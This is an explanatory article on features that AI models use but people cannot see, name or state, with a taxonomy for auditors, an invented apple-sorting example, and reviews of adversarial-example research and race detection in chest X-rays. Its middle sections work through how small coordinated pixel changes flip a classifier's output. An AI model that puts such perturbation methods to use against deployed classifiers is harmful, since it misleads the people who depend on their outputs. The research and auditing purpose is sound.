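# Imperceptible, unnamed, compound and inexpressible: kinds of non-human features in AI models and the audits each can defeat

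## What is a feature, and in what four ways can one be non-human?

In machine learning, a feature is a property that varies from case to case and that a model can use to reach its output. Programmers used to choose features by hand, such as the number of exclamation marks in an email for a spam filter. A neural network, the kind of model behind current image classifiers and chatbots, learns its own features from examples, and nobody writes them down. Many of them match ideas people already have, such as fur, a smile or a rude tone, but others do not. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a study of the patterns that researchers extract from language models, reports that some patterns fit familiar concepts while many others "resist straightforward interpretation".

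The mismatch is a problem for anyone auditing a model, which means examining it to find out which features it relies on and whether any of them are unwanted. An auditor who suspects a hiring model of using postcodes knows what to look for, because postcodes have a name and anyone can read one off a form. A non-human feature is one that the model uses but that people do not sense, have no name for, or cannot state, so the auditor has no such starting point.

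Non-human features come in four kinds. An imperceptible feature is one that people cannot detect with their unaided senses, even after practice. People can learn to recognise an unnamed feature, but they have no word or standard description for it. A compound feature combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, so people can state it precisely once somebody has found it. An inexpressible feature is one that people cannot adequately state in human terms. The distinction matters in practice because an audit that exposes one kind can miss another.

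### Features in the input and features inside the model

Researchers use the same word for something in the input and for something inside the model.

Whether a photograph shows whiskers is a feature of the input. It varies between photographs, and a model that sorts cats from lorries can use it to tell the two apart. The date a photograph was taken also varies, but a model that receives only the pixels cannot use the date unless it leaves some trace in them, such as the long shadows of winter.

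Inside the model, a feature is usually a direction. A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. At each layer, the input becomes a list of numbers, one for each unit or "neuron", and this list is the model's internal state at that layer. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each number, and the weighted numbers are added to give a total. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If the total for the furriness direction is high, the model is representing the input as very furry at that layer.

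Suppose a layer had only two neurons, and the recipe for furriness were 0.6 times the first neuron's value plus 0.8 times the second's. A photograph of a rabbit that produced the state (3, 4) would score 5, and a photograph of a kettle that produced (4, −3) would score 0. Neither neuron alone would measure furriness, and the first neuron's value is higher for the kettle. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.

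*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives the general form. For an input x, the internal state a(x) is a sum over the n features that the layer encodes:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

Each φ is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is a number that measures how strongly the matching pattern is present in the input. The formula connects the two meanings of "feature", since every direction inside the model corresponds to some pattern in the input. The pattern may be very complicated even when the direction is simple. To find out what an internal feature is, a person therefore has to collect inputs with high and low values of f(x) and work out what distinguishes them.

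A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pack five features into two numbers. When each feature was rarely present, the five directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, which means that a strong reading on one feature looks like a weak reading on its neighbours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the idea that large language models work this way as still a hypothesis, and the idea that features are straight directions as a useful approximation. Some features have other shapes. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

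There is no agreed definition of a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different objects called features: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary of directions, and a node in a circuit, which is a part of the network that produces some behaviour. The choice of definition changes what an auditor finds. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared a random set of dictionary entries with the neuron that best matched each one and found almost no resemblance in meaning. An auditor who examined that model neuron by neuron would therefore have listed different features from one who used the dictionary.

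Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any of them. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition leaves out too much. For example, they suggest that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might discover a chemical structure that matters for folding but that nobody understands at first. They settled on defining a feature as any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

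Some definitions still restrict features to what people understand. Barez and colleagues allow that a concept need not have any natural human description, yet a page later they use "feature" for representations "corresponding to a human-interpretable concept". Taken literally, that wording rules out non-human features by definition. The wide sense is more useful to an auditor. In that sense, a feature is a property of an input, or of a model's internal state, that varies between cases and that a model can use. Whether anyone understands the feature is then a separate question that an experiment can settle.

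"Can use" also needs care because, as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability*, any set of internal states, however arbitrary, defines a property in the mathematical sense, and most such properties play no role in how the model works. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the computation.

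### How auditors look for features

Auditors have six main methods, and they differ in what the auditor must know beforehand.

Reading the data means looking through the model's training examples and labels for anything that correlates with the label but shouldn't. This requires no access to the model, but the reader must be able to notice the pattern.

A behavioural test feeds the model chosen inputs and records the outputs without examining the model's internals. To check whether a hiring model uses postcodes, the auditor changes only the postcode on an application and compares the outputs. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

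A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a named concept from a model's internal state. They might record the state for a thousand sentences in the past tense and a thousand in the present, then test whether the probe can tell the two groups apart. A good score shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Nobody has to name a concept in advance, but a person or another model must then describe each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features lie along straight directions and that few are active at a time.

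A text decoder turns a model's internal state into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one language model writes a description of the state and another tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the second model is necessary because nobody knows what the state encodes, so nobody can directly check whether the description is right.

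In an intervention, the auditor changes the model's internal state and observes the effect on its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a rhyming couplet that was on course to end with "rabbit", and pushed the internal state towards "mouse". This changed the rhyme about half the time. Interventions matter because the other methods can mislead. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which dictionary entries matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on what the model computed.

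Auditors often combine these methods. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For one prompt that drew a reply in Russian, the text decoder's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, so the researchers changed it to champagne, but the model still replied in Russian. They then found the cause in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not. The investigation involved only familiar concepts, including "the user's first language", which a description could name.

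### Four tests

Auditors can find out which kind of non-human feature they have by starting with two piles of cases, one where the feature is present and one where it is absent. For an internal feature, the piles are inputs that score high on the direction and inputs that score low. Auditors can then run four tests on the same two piles.

1. The perception test. Can people tell the piles apart with their unaided senses? The auditor mixes the cases, removes the labels and sees whether people sort them better than chance.
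2. The practice test. Can people learn to tell them apart with feedback? They get the right answer after each attempt, and then face cases they have never seen, so that memory alone will not help.
3. The statement test. Can anyone state the rule exactly in concepts that people already have? "Exactly" means that a stranger who follows the statement sorts new cases the way the model does.
4. The usability test. Is there any statement at all that a person could use? It has to be short enough to apply, and it may contain a new word, provided that people can learn to apply the word.

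If people fail both the perception test and the practice test, the feature is imperceptible. If they pass the practice test but nobody can state the rule, it is unnamed. If somebody can state the rule but people had not been grouping cases that way, it is compound. If the feature fails the usability test, it is inexpressible, either in the weak sense that a statement exists but is too long to use, or in the strong sense that no statement is possible.

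To illustrate the tests, suppose a packing plant photographs every apple, and an image classifier sends bruised fruit to the juicer. The bruises lie under the skin, so workers check the classifier by cutting apples open, and they find that it does well. Auditors then isolate five of the features it uses.

One is a brown patch on the skin. Everybody sees it, everybody can say what it is, and there is nothing non-human about it.

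Another feature, a faint ripple, is imperceptible. One of the plant's two cameras has a faulty sensor that lays stripes over every picture, eight pixels apart and spanning less than one two-hundredth of the range from black to white. That camera happens to stand over the belt that carries fruit from the orchard with the roughest pickers, so the ripple goes along with bruising. Nobody can see the ripple, even with practice, but the rule for it takes one line to write, and software that measures repeating patterns would find it at once.

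The classifier also responds to the way the skin catches the light around the stalk. New workers sort these photographs no better than chance. After three hundred apples, with the right answer given after each, they get nine out of ten right. When asked what they look for, one worker says the skin looks tired and another says it looks flat, but neither answer helps a newcomer. This feature is unnamed, though the plant could coin a word for it and teach that word by showing people apples, as it did to train the workers.

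A fourth feature is compound, a combination of simpler ones. The classifier marks an apple down when the stalk leans left, the sticker is missing and the shadow touches the edge of the picture, perhaps because apples that have rolled along the belt tend to end up like that. Each part is easy to see, and anyone who hears the rule can apply it, but nobody would think of putting the parts together.

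The last feature is a direction in one of the classifier's middle layers. When the auditors remove it, the verdict changes on one apple in fifty, so the classifier does use it. They print the hundred photographs that score highest and the hundred that score lowest. The pictures differ in many visible ways, but none of these differences matches the scores. Even after practice, the workers do no better than chance, and every description anyone proposes fails on new photographs. The only exact description available is the classifier's own arithmetic, which takes several million multiplications. The feature is therefore inexpressible, at least in the weak sense.

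| Feature of the invented classifier | Perception test | Practice test | Statement test | Usability test | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown patch | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Human |
| Faint ripple | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Imperceptible |
| Look of the skin near the stalk | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass, with a new word | Unnamed |
| Stalk, sticker and shadow | Fail until someone gives the rule | Uncertain | Pass | Pass | Compound |
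| Direction in a middle layer | Fail | Fail | Only as millions of multiplications | Fail | Inexpressible |

Even with the last of these, the auditors can give the direction a number, find it again later and measure it in any photograph. Pierucci and colleagues call this designation, or picking out a feature by its coordinates, an identifier or a procedure without saying what it means. Interpretation is the further step of saying in human concepts what the feature distinguishes, and it can fail even when designation succeeds.

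The verdict "inexpressible" is also less secure than the others. The plant can show that a feature is unnamed by training some workers to recognize it, and that a feature is compound by writing down the rule. The auditors' only evidence that a feature is inexpressible is a list of descriptions that failed, and someone may later find one that works. Whether any feature could be inexpressible in the strong sense is a question of principle, so no number of failed descriptions can settle it.

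### Where the kinds overlap

Auditors should run all four tests even after a feature has failed one, because the kinds are not exclusive. The ripple, for example, is both imperceptible and compound, since it combines the familiar concepts "stripes", "eight pixels" and "faint". An auditor can find it with the right software but not by looking.

The direction in the middle layer is also imperceptible under a strict reading of the definition, because nobody can detect it by eye, but it is hidden for a different reason than the ripple. Any worker can sort the photographs once the ripple's contrast is turned up fifty times. No such adjustment would reveal the direction, because the workers can already see everything in the pictures that a better lens would show them.

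Compound and inexpressible features differ in how long their descriptions are. Multiplication and addition are familiar concepts, so the classifier's arithmetic is technically an exact description in familiar concepts, but an extremely long one. To make the distinction meaningful, an auditor has to set a length limit in advance. A one-sentence description is clearly usable, and one with a million steps is not. A page of conditions falls in between, because whether a specialist could apply it may depend on how patient or tired they are.

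### Non-human to whom, and when

Each of the four tests requires specifying who the people are, what equipment and words they have, and when the test takes place.

Chess is the clearest case of dependence on the observer. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and their analysis suggested that some of these went beyond what human players knew. They then showed positions illustrating the concepts to four top grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind, and all four got better at solving such positions. The result doesn't suggest that a club player would have learned the same thing from the same positions, and a practice test run at a chess club might well have had the opposite result. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't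 Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe these concepts as "alien, but learnable", and stress that a concept has to be within reach of the particular learner.

The result of a perception test also depends on how the question is worded. Researchers can generate pictures that look like meaningless texture to a person but that an image classifier labels with great confidence. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reports an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed which label a computer had given such pictures, and did well above chance on most of them. So people had some access to whatever the classifier was responding to, but a test that asked only "What does this picture show?" would have missed it.

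Instruments such as magnifying glasses and spectrometers make some imperceptible features perceptible. They can also create features that people have no sense for. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of electronic noses, which register a smell as the combined response of an array of gas sensors over time. A model that works from those readings may consistently distinguish between smells in ways that correspond to nothing people can smell.

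Whether a feature has a name depends largely on the vocabulary of the language used to describe it. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, where English has one. If a model treated the two as different colours, its feature would have a name in Russian but need a phrase in English. How easily people can name smells also varies sharply from language to language. Pierucci and colleagues, who collect these examples, add that people can make a distinction without having a word for it. English speakers, for instance, can see that navy is darker than sky blue.

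Whether a feature is compound depends on which concepts count as simple. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented colour word, and Buckner applies it to neural networks. A thing is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. To an English speaker, this is an odd compound. But to someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, "green" is the odd compound, because it means grue before the date and bleen afterwards. There is no logical reason to prefer either vocabulary. W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. That may explain why people agree on what is simple, but it gives no reason to expect a network with a different history to agree with them.

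A claim that a feature is non-human needs a date, because people learn. The grandmasters' concepts were beyond human players before the study but within reach of at least four of them afterwards. Other ideas stay out of reach for longer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, and nine years later Hewitt and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet understood the general idea behind it. A careful auditor would say who cannot perceive a feature, under what conditions and as of when, for example "imperceptible to untrained adults at an ordinary screen, as of this month", so that another auditor can check the claim.

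### Other ways to divide the territory

Pierucci and colleagues divide the territory in two. They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, H for those among them that people can adequately relate to concepts they have, and X for the remainder, so that

M = H ∪ X, with nothing in both H and X.

The members of X are "xeno-representations". The division is useful for separating whether researchers have found something in a model from whether they understand it. But X contains features of different kinds. The paper excludes unfamiliar combinations of familiar things, such as the mermaid and the centaur, from X. Yet the first entry in its table of hypothetical xeno-representations is the "Echoid", which makes distant words in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. The paper acknowledges that this regularity "can still be completely described in human terms",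 which makes it a compound feature, much like the stalk, the sticker and the shadow. The same table includes the "latent attractor", which gathers unrelated inputs into one region of the model's internal space for no reason that anyone can identify. X therefore groups a feature that can be described in one sentence with one that no known sentence describes.

H has a similar problem. The ripple can be adequately described, so it correctly belongs in H, among the features that people can interpret. But this puts a signal that no human could see in the same class as a brown patch, and an auditor who assumed that the features in H were safe would never look for it.

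Hewitt and colleagues also draw two regions, one for the concepts of machines and one for the concepts of people, but theirs overlap. They use "concept" broadly, to include ways of grouping things, ways of evaluating them, and skills. Their scheme leaves room for human concepts that machines lack, which the scheme of Pierucci and colleagues sets aside. Even in the overlap, Hewitt and colleagues expect careful inspection to show that the machine's version of a concept differs from the human one, which a simple split between human and non-human misses. For example, some years ago researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has mapped.

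Their picture does not show why people lack a concept. People may be unable to sense the signal, they may not have been shown enough examples, or the description may take a whole book. Their remedy of coining new words suits the look of the skin near the stalk, but it does little for the ripple until someone supplies an instrument. They also concede that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. On that view, inexpressible features exist only in the weak sense.

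Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer to separating the kinds. They distinguish concepts that people and machines share, machine concepts that people could come to understand with effort, translation or good explanations, and "Alien Concepts", which are effectively untranslatable. This allows for the difference between what people have not learned and what they cannot learn. However, the middle group still mixes the ripple, which people would need a measuring device to detect, with the look of the skin, which they would need training to recognize, and the rule about the sticker, which could be explained in a sentence. The word "effectively" also covers both concepts that would take too long to translate and concepts that cannot be translated at all.

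The four kinds classify features by the access people have to them, not by where they come from. Buckner sorts by origin. Some features that people find inscrutable may be real regularities in the world that only "alien" perception can detect, while others may be artefacts of the way neural networks process data, comparable to lens flare in a photograph. Artefacts can still be useful for prediction. A feature of any given kind can have either origin, so an auditor who has established that a feature is unnamed does not yet know whether it will remain predictive in other settings. In the packing plant, the ripple comes from a camera and the look of the skin comes from the apple. If the plant buys new cameras, the classifier loses the ripple but can still use the look of the skin.

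## How can a signal too faint for human senses predict the right answer?

Anyone could see the regular ripple in the apple photographs after turning up the contrast. Other imperceptible signals are spread so thinly across a whole picture that no single part shows anything. A classifier can still use such a signal by adding the parts together.

### Pooling weak signals

In a simple example, every image belongs to class A or class B and has 50,000 pixels, about as many as a picture 224 pixels square. At every pixel, class A images are brighter on average than class B images by 0.02 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much that pixel's brightness varies from one image to the next. For a pixel with a standard deviation of 50 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the difference is one level. The example assumes for now that the pixels vary independently of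 one another.

Someone who had to name the class from one pixel would set a cut-off halfway between the two averages and be right about 50.4% of the time. Now add up all the pixels. The difference between the classes grows in proportion to their number, to 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000. The random variation grows only with the square root of their number, to about 224, because chance ups and downs mostly cancel. The two classes are therefore 1,000 / 224 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them gives the right answer about 98.7% of the time. In general, for n independent pixels that each differ by d standard deviations,

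separation = d√n, and accuracy = Φ(d√n / 2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

The same sum makes the classifier easy to fool. If an attacker darkens every pixel of a class A image by 0.02 standard deviations, the total falls by 1,000, which is the whole distance between the classes. Accuracy on class A images drops from 98.7% to 1.3%, although no pixel changes by more than one brightness level. A shift half as large reduces accuracy on these images to 50%. If the attacker instead darkens or brightens each pixel at random by the same amount, the total typically moves by only 4.5 and accuracy barely changes. A classifier that handles random noise well may therefore still fail when the changes are coordinated.

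Pixels in real images are correlated, which can make the classifier much less accurate. If every pair of pixels had a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because a brighter lamp brightens the whole picture slightly, the random variation in the total would rise from 224 to about 5,000, and accuracy would fall to 54%. The classifier could avoid most of that loss if the classes differed by a pattern of lighter and darker pixels, because it could cancel the lamp's effect by adding some pixels and subtracting others. Training a neural network involves, among other things, searching for weights that do this.

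Pooling also works on other data, including word choice in text. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that a model could tell Black from White hospital patients using only vital signs. It scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.78 among patients matched on age.

### Useful features and robust ones

As the arithmetic predicts, a small change to a photograph of a bear can make an image classifier label it "truck", even if a person would dismiss the change as noise or not notice it at all. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. For several years, most explanations treated these errors as malfunctions caused by accidents in the training data or by the large number of dimensions in an image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the perturbations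 change features that actually predict the label.

Their definitions apply to a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns each input x into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E means the average over the data. The feature is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ from an allowed set Δ:

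E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. The pooled sum of 50,000 pixels is such a feature. Its average agreement with the label is 0.91, but this falls to −0.91 if the attacker can shift each pixel by 0.02 standard deviations.

A non-robust feature can be perceptible. For example, a faint watermark on a white page is visible, but a tiny change removes it. An imperceptible feature may also survive every small change that anyone tries. Robustness depends on the set Δ of small changes being considered, which people usually choose because they think those changes shouldn't matter. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because it rewards the use of any feature that predicts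 the label.

They also worked through a case close to the pooling sum, in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points around an average of +μ or −μ, with a spread described by a matrix Σ. The best classification for an image x is then the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Σ⁻¹ puts heavy weight on directions in which the images hardly vary, so a small push in one of those directions can change the answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from the most damaging version of each image instead of the original. Here, that has the same effect as adding artificial spread in the sensitive directions, so the classifier relies on them less, even though they help it on ordinary data.

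### Two altered datasets

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real image collections contain non-robust features by building new training sets from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by about 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

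The researchers meant the robust dataset to contain only robust features. For each training image, they recorded the internal state it produced in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained, or robust, classifier. They then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image until it produced nearly the same state, and gave the result the first image's label. Features that the robust classifier ignored stayed as they were in the random starting image, so they no longer predicted the label. The researchers trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier in place of the robust one.

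| Training images | Training method | Accuracy without attack | Under attack of length 0.25 | Under attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control dataset | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A change to the images alone therefore made ordinary training produce a partly robust classifier, though one well short of what adversarial training achieves.

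Ilyas and colleagues used the relabelled dataset to test whether non-robust features are enough on their own to predict the right class. For each photograph, they chose a wrong class, added a perturbation of length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary classifier choose that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled. A new classifier trained on them scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, where guessing would give 10%. In the same test on a simplified, nine-class version of the larger ImageNet collection, the score was 87.9%.

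In a stricter version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a frog. Visible features now predicted the wrong label perfectly, so a classifier that learned from them would call ordinary dogs frogs. The new classifier still labelled 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and followed the false rule on only 16.2%. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained classifier, which is harder to fool with such changes, accuracy was 5.8% and 65.5% of answers followed the false rule, because the new classifier relied on visible features instead. The contrast is strong evidence that the perturbations from the ordinary classifier carried information about the true classes.

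### Bugs, features or overlap?

Three months later, the online journal Distill published a set of replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces them. Two of the replies bear on what the relabelled dataset shows.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation towards "frog" might also slightly strengthen visible frog features, and that a classifier could combine these traces. He found that this leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy when the wrong labels are random. Ilyas and colleagues answered that assigning wrong labels by a fixed rule controls for the leakage, because the visible features then strongly indicate the wrong class. Their answer is convincing for the 43.7% accuracy, but the 63.3% is still somewhat inflated.

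Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one classifier but do not transfer to others. A new classifier could learn almost nothing from them, so they are faults of a particular network rather than properties of the data. This is consistent with the original result, because Ilyas and colleagues had never ruled out other sources of error. But an auditor who finds an adversarial example cannot assume that a useful feature caused it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, say the exchange refined their understanding, partly because one contribution had found ways to visualise useful non-robust features.

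*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raised a later challenge by testing whether non-robust features remain useful to a network that learns in another way. The original experiments used only supervised learning, in which the network sees a label for every image. Li and colleagues added three methods that need no labels: matching two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained networks on images with only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal states. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original photographs. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

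Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between different network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same design that had learned in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method. They had extracted the features from supervised networks, which could have favoured supervised learning, but features extracted from networks trained with the other methods did not transfer either.

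They also questioned the robust dataset. A classifier trained on it kept 14.35% accuracy under the older type of attack and 12.37% under a stronger one, AutoAttack, when each pixel could move by up to 4 levels out of 255. Networks trained without labels on the same kind of data showed almost no robustness.

This weakens the idea that the patterns in imperceptible perturbations are regularities any good learner would find. In Buckner's terms, they look more like artefacts. But a supervised classifier can still learn from these perturbations and then classify ordinary photographs, which is the finding that matters most to an auditor.

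Two papers from 2025 put the cause inside the network. Both start from the overlapping feature directions that Elhage and colleagues described, which cause weak false readings on neighbouring features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how networks suppress these readings by ignoring any below a threshold. This works as long as the interference stays small, which is likely when features occur more or less at random, but an attacker can choose which ones to activate. Suppose that 400 features unrelated to trucks each overlap the "truck" direction by 0.05. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the truck reading, which the threshold removes. Raising all 400 by 0.1 adds 2. This is the same pooling sum as before, except that the attacker does the pooling.

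*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested the idea in toy networks and in vision transformers, a common type of image model. How features occurred together in the data shaped how their directions overlapped, and the overlaps predicted which classes were easiest to attack and whether an attack on one network would work on another. The experiments show that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not show that every vulnerability comes from overlap. Interference alone also does not obviously explain why a new network trained on the relabelled dataset learned something true about ordinary photographs. The two accounts are compatible, and both may apply to the same network.

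### How sharp is the human limit?

Calling these perturbations imperceptible assumes that people get nothing from them. Two sets of experiments have tested the assumption.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran the label-guessing experiments that Buckner describes. In the simplest of the eight experiments, about 200 people saw 48 meaningless-looking images and chose between the classifier's label and a random one. They picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and 98% of participants beat chance. In another experiment, which used eight pictures that resemble television static, 81% of participants beat chance and accuracy improved over the trials. The signal in those pictures therefore fits the definition of an unnamed feature better than that of an imperceptible one.

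Dujmović and colleagues disputed how much this shows. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, they report that participants often made educated guesses from superficial properties such as colour, and that people's agreement with the models fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the images and alternative answers. Zhou and Firestone had used only pictures with visible patterns, and they doubted that anyone could read a perturbation that makes tiny changes to every pixel. Some perturbations are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, so people may miss them because of the limits of the screen or the eye, rather than because of how they recognise objects.

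In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested perturbations nearer to that size. In their first experiment, 38 people saw briefly flashed pictures altered by up to 32 levels out of 255. They chose the attacker's class roughly 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the same perturbation was upside down. Later experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. In the most informative of these, 389 people saw two copies of one photograph, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some questions were about which copy was more like a cat, others about which was more like a truck. The pair was the same for both questions, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain answers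 that changed with the question.

Even at 2 levels, the perturbation had a reliable but very small effect on people, who chose in its direction 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the change. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks respond to. In a further experiment, people strongly preferred perturbations made by a network that relies more on shape. These perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects.

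A result of 52% is hard to classify in a pass-or-fail perception test. One person learns almost nothing from looking at one pair, but judgements can be pooled, just as pixels can. If judgements were independent and each had a 52% chance of being right, a majority vote of about 3,100 of them would reach 98.7%, the accuracy of the pooled classifier. A claim that a signal is imperceptible should therefore include how many people looked and how often.

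The task also matters, since noticing that an image has been altered is different from judging which copy looks more like a cat. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a design for the detection task. Each of 330 participants judges 50 images, with every photograph shown once unaltered and once altered by each of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. An auditor could use the same design to find the strength at which people begin to notice an alteration.

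The gap between people and networks may also narrow because people make some of the same errors. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), attacks that fool the most robust networks often make people misclassify the image too.

### Patients' race in medical scans

Perturbations are artificial, but signals that experts cannot see also occur in ordinary data, and the best-known case comes from medical scans. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than a biological category. They measured the networks' performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient from a group receives a higher score for that group than a randomly chosen patient from outside it.

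For Black patients, the networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on X-rays from a different dataset. On mammograms they scored about 0.8. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

The obvious explanations accounted for little. A model that knew only body-mass index scored 0.55, one that knew only the diagnoses scored at most 0.61, and one that combined age, sex, disease and build scored 0.65. Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images to find out where the signal was:

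- A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail. Performance held up until the images were severely blurred.
- A high-pass filter removes broad shapes and keeps fine detail. Performance stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.
- At a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels or more, the score stayed above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels it was better than chance.
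- Added noise lowered the score to between 0.74 and 0.80.
- In most cases, one ninth of the picture gave nearly the same result as the whole.
- Removing the brightest areas, which include bone, left the score at about 0.95. Average brightness alone gave 0.50, no better than guessing.

These results could come from many weak cues scattered over the picture or from a single cue that leaves traces everywhere, such as the way a machine processes the whole image. The filters cannot distinguish between the two. The score fell to 0.75 when the training set contained the same mix of diseases for each group, which fits poorly with the claim that disease plays no part. However, a balanced set may also be smaller, which would lower the score regardless of disease.

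Later research has found several contributing cues. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces part of the signal to how staff take and process the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), in a review of earlier work, lists the patient's position relative to the machine as a major contributor. Gichoya and colleagues had found that the signal remained in data from one hospital or one type of equipment, but positions and settings can vary within a hospital. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the signal lies in the number of pixels at each level of grey, regardless of their arrangement. That would explain why no region of the picture matters much, though a patient's build also affects those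 counts.

*RadDiff* (2026) used a system that describes in words how two sets of scans differ. The researchers trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, then compared scans that the classifier confidently labelled White with those it confidently labelled Asian. They concluded that non-biological differences largely drive the predictions.

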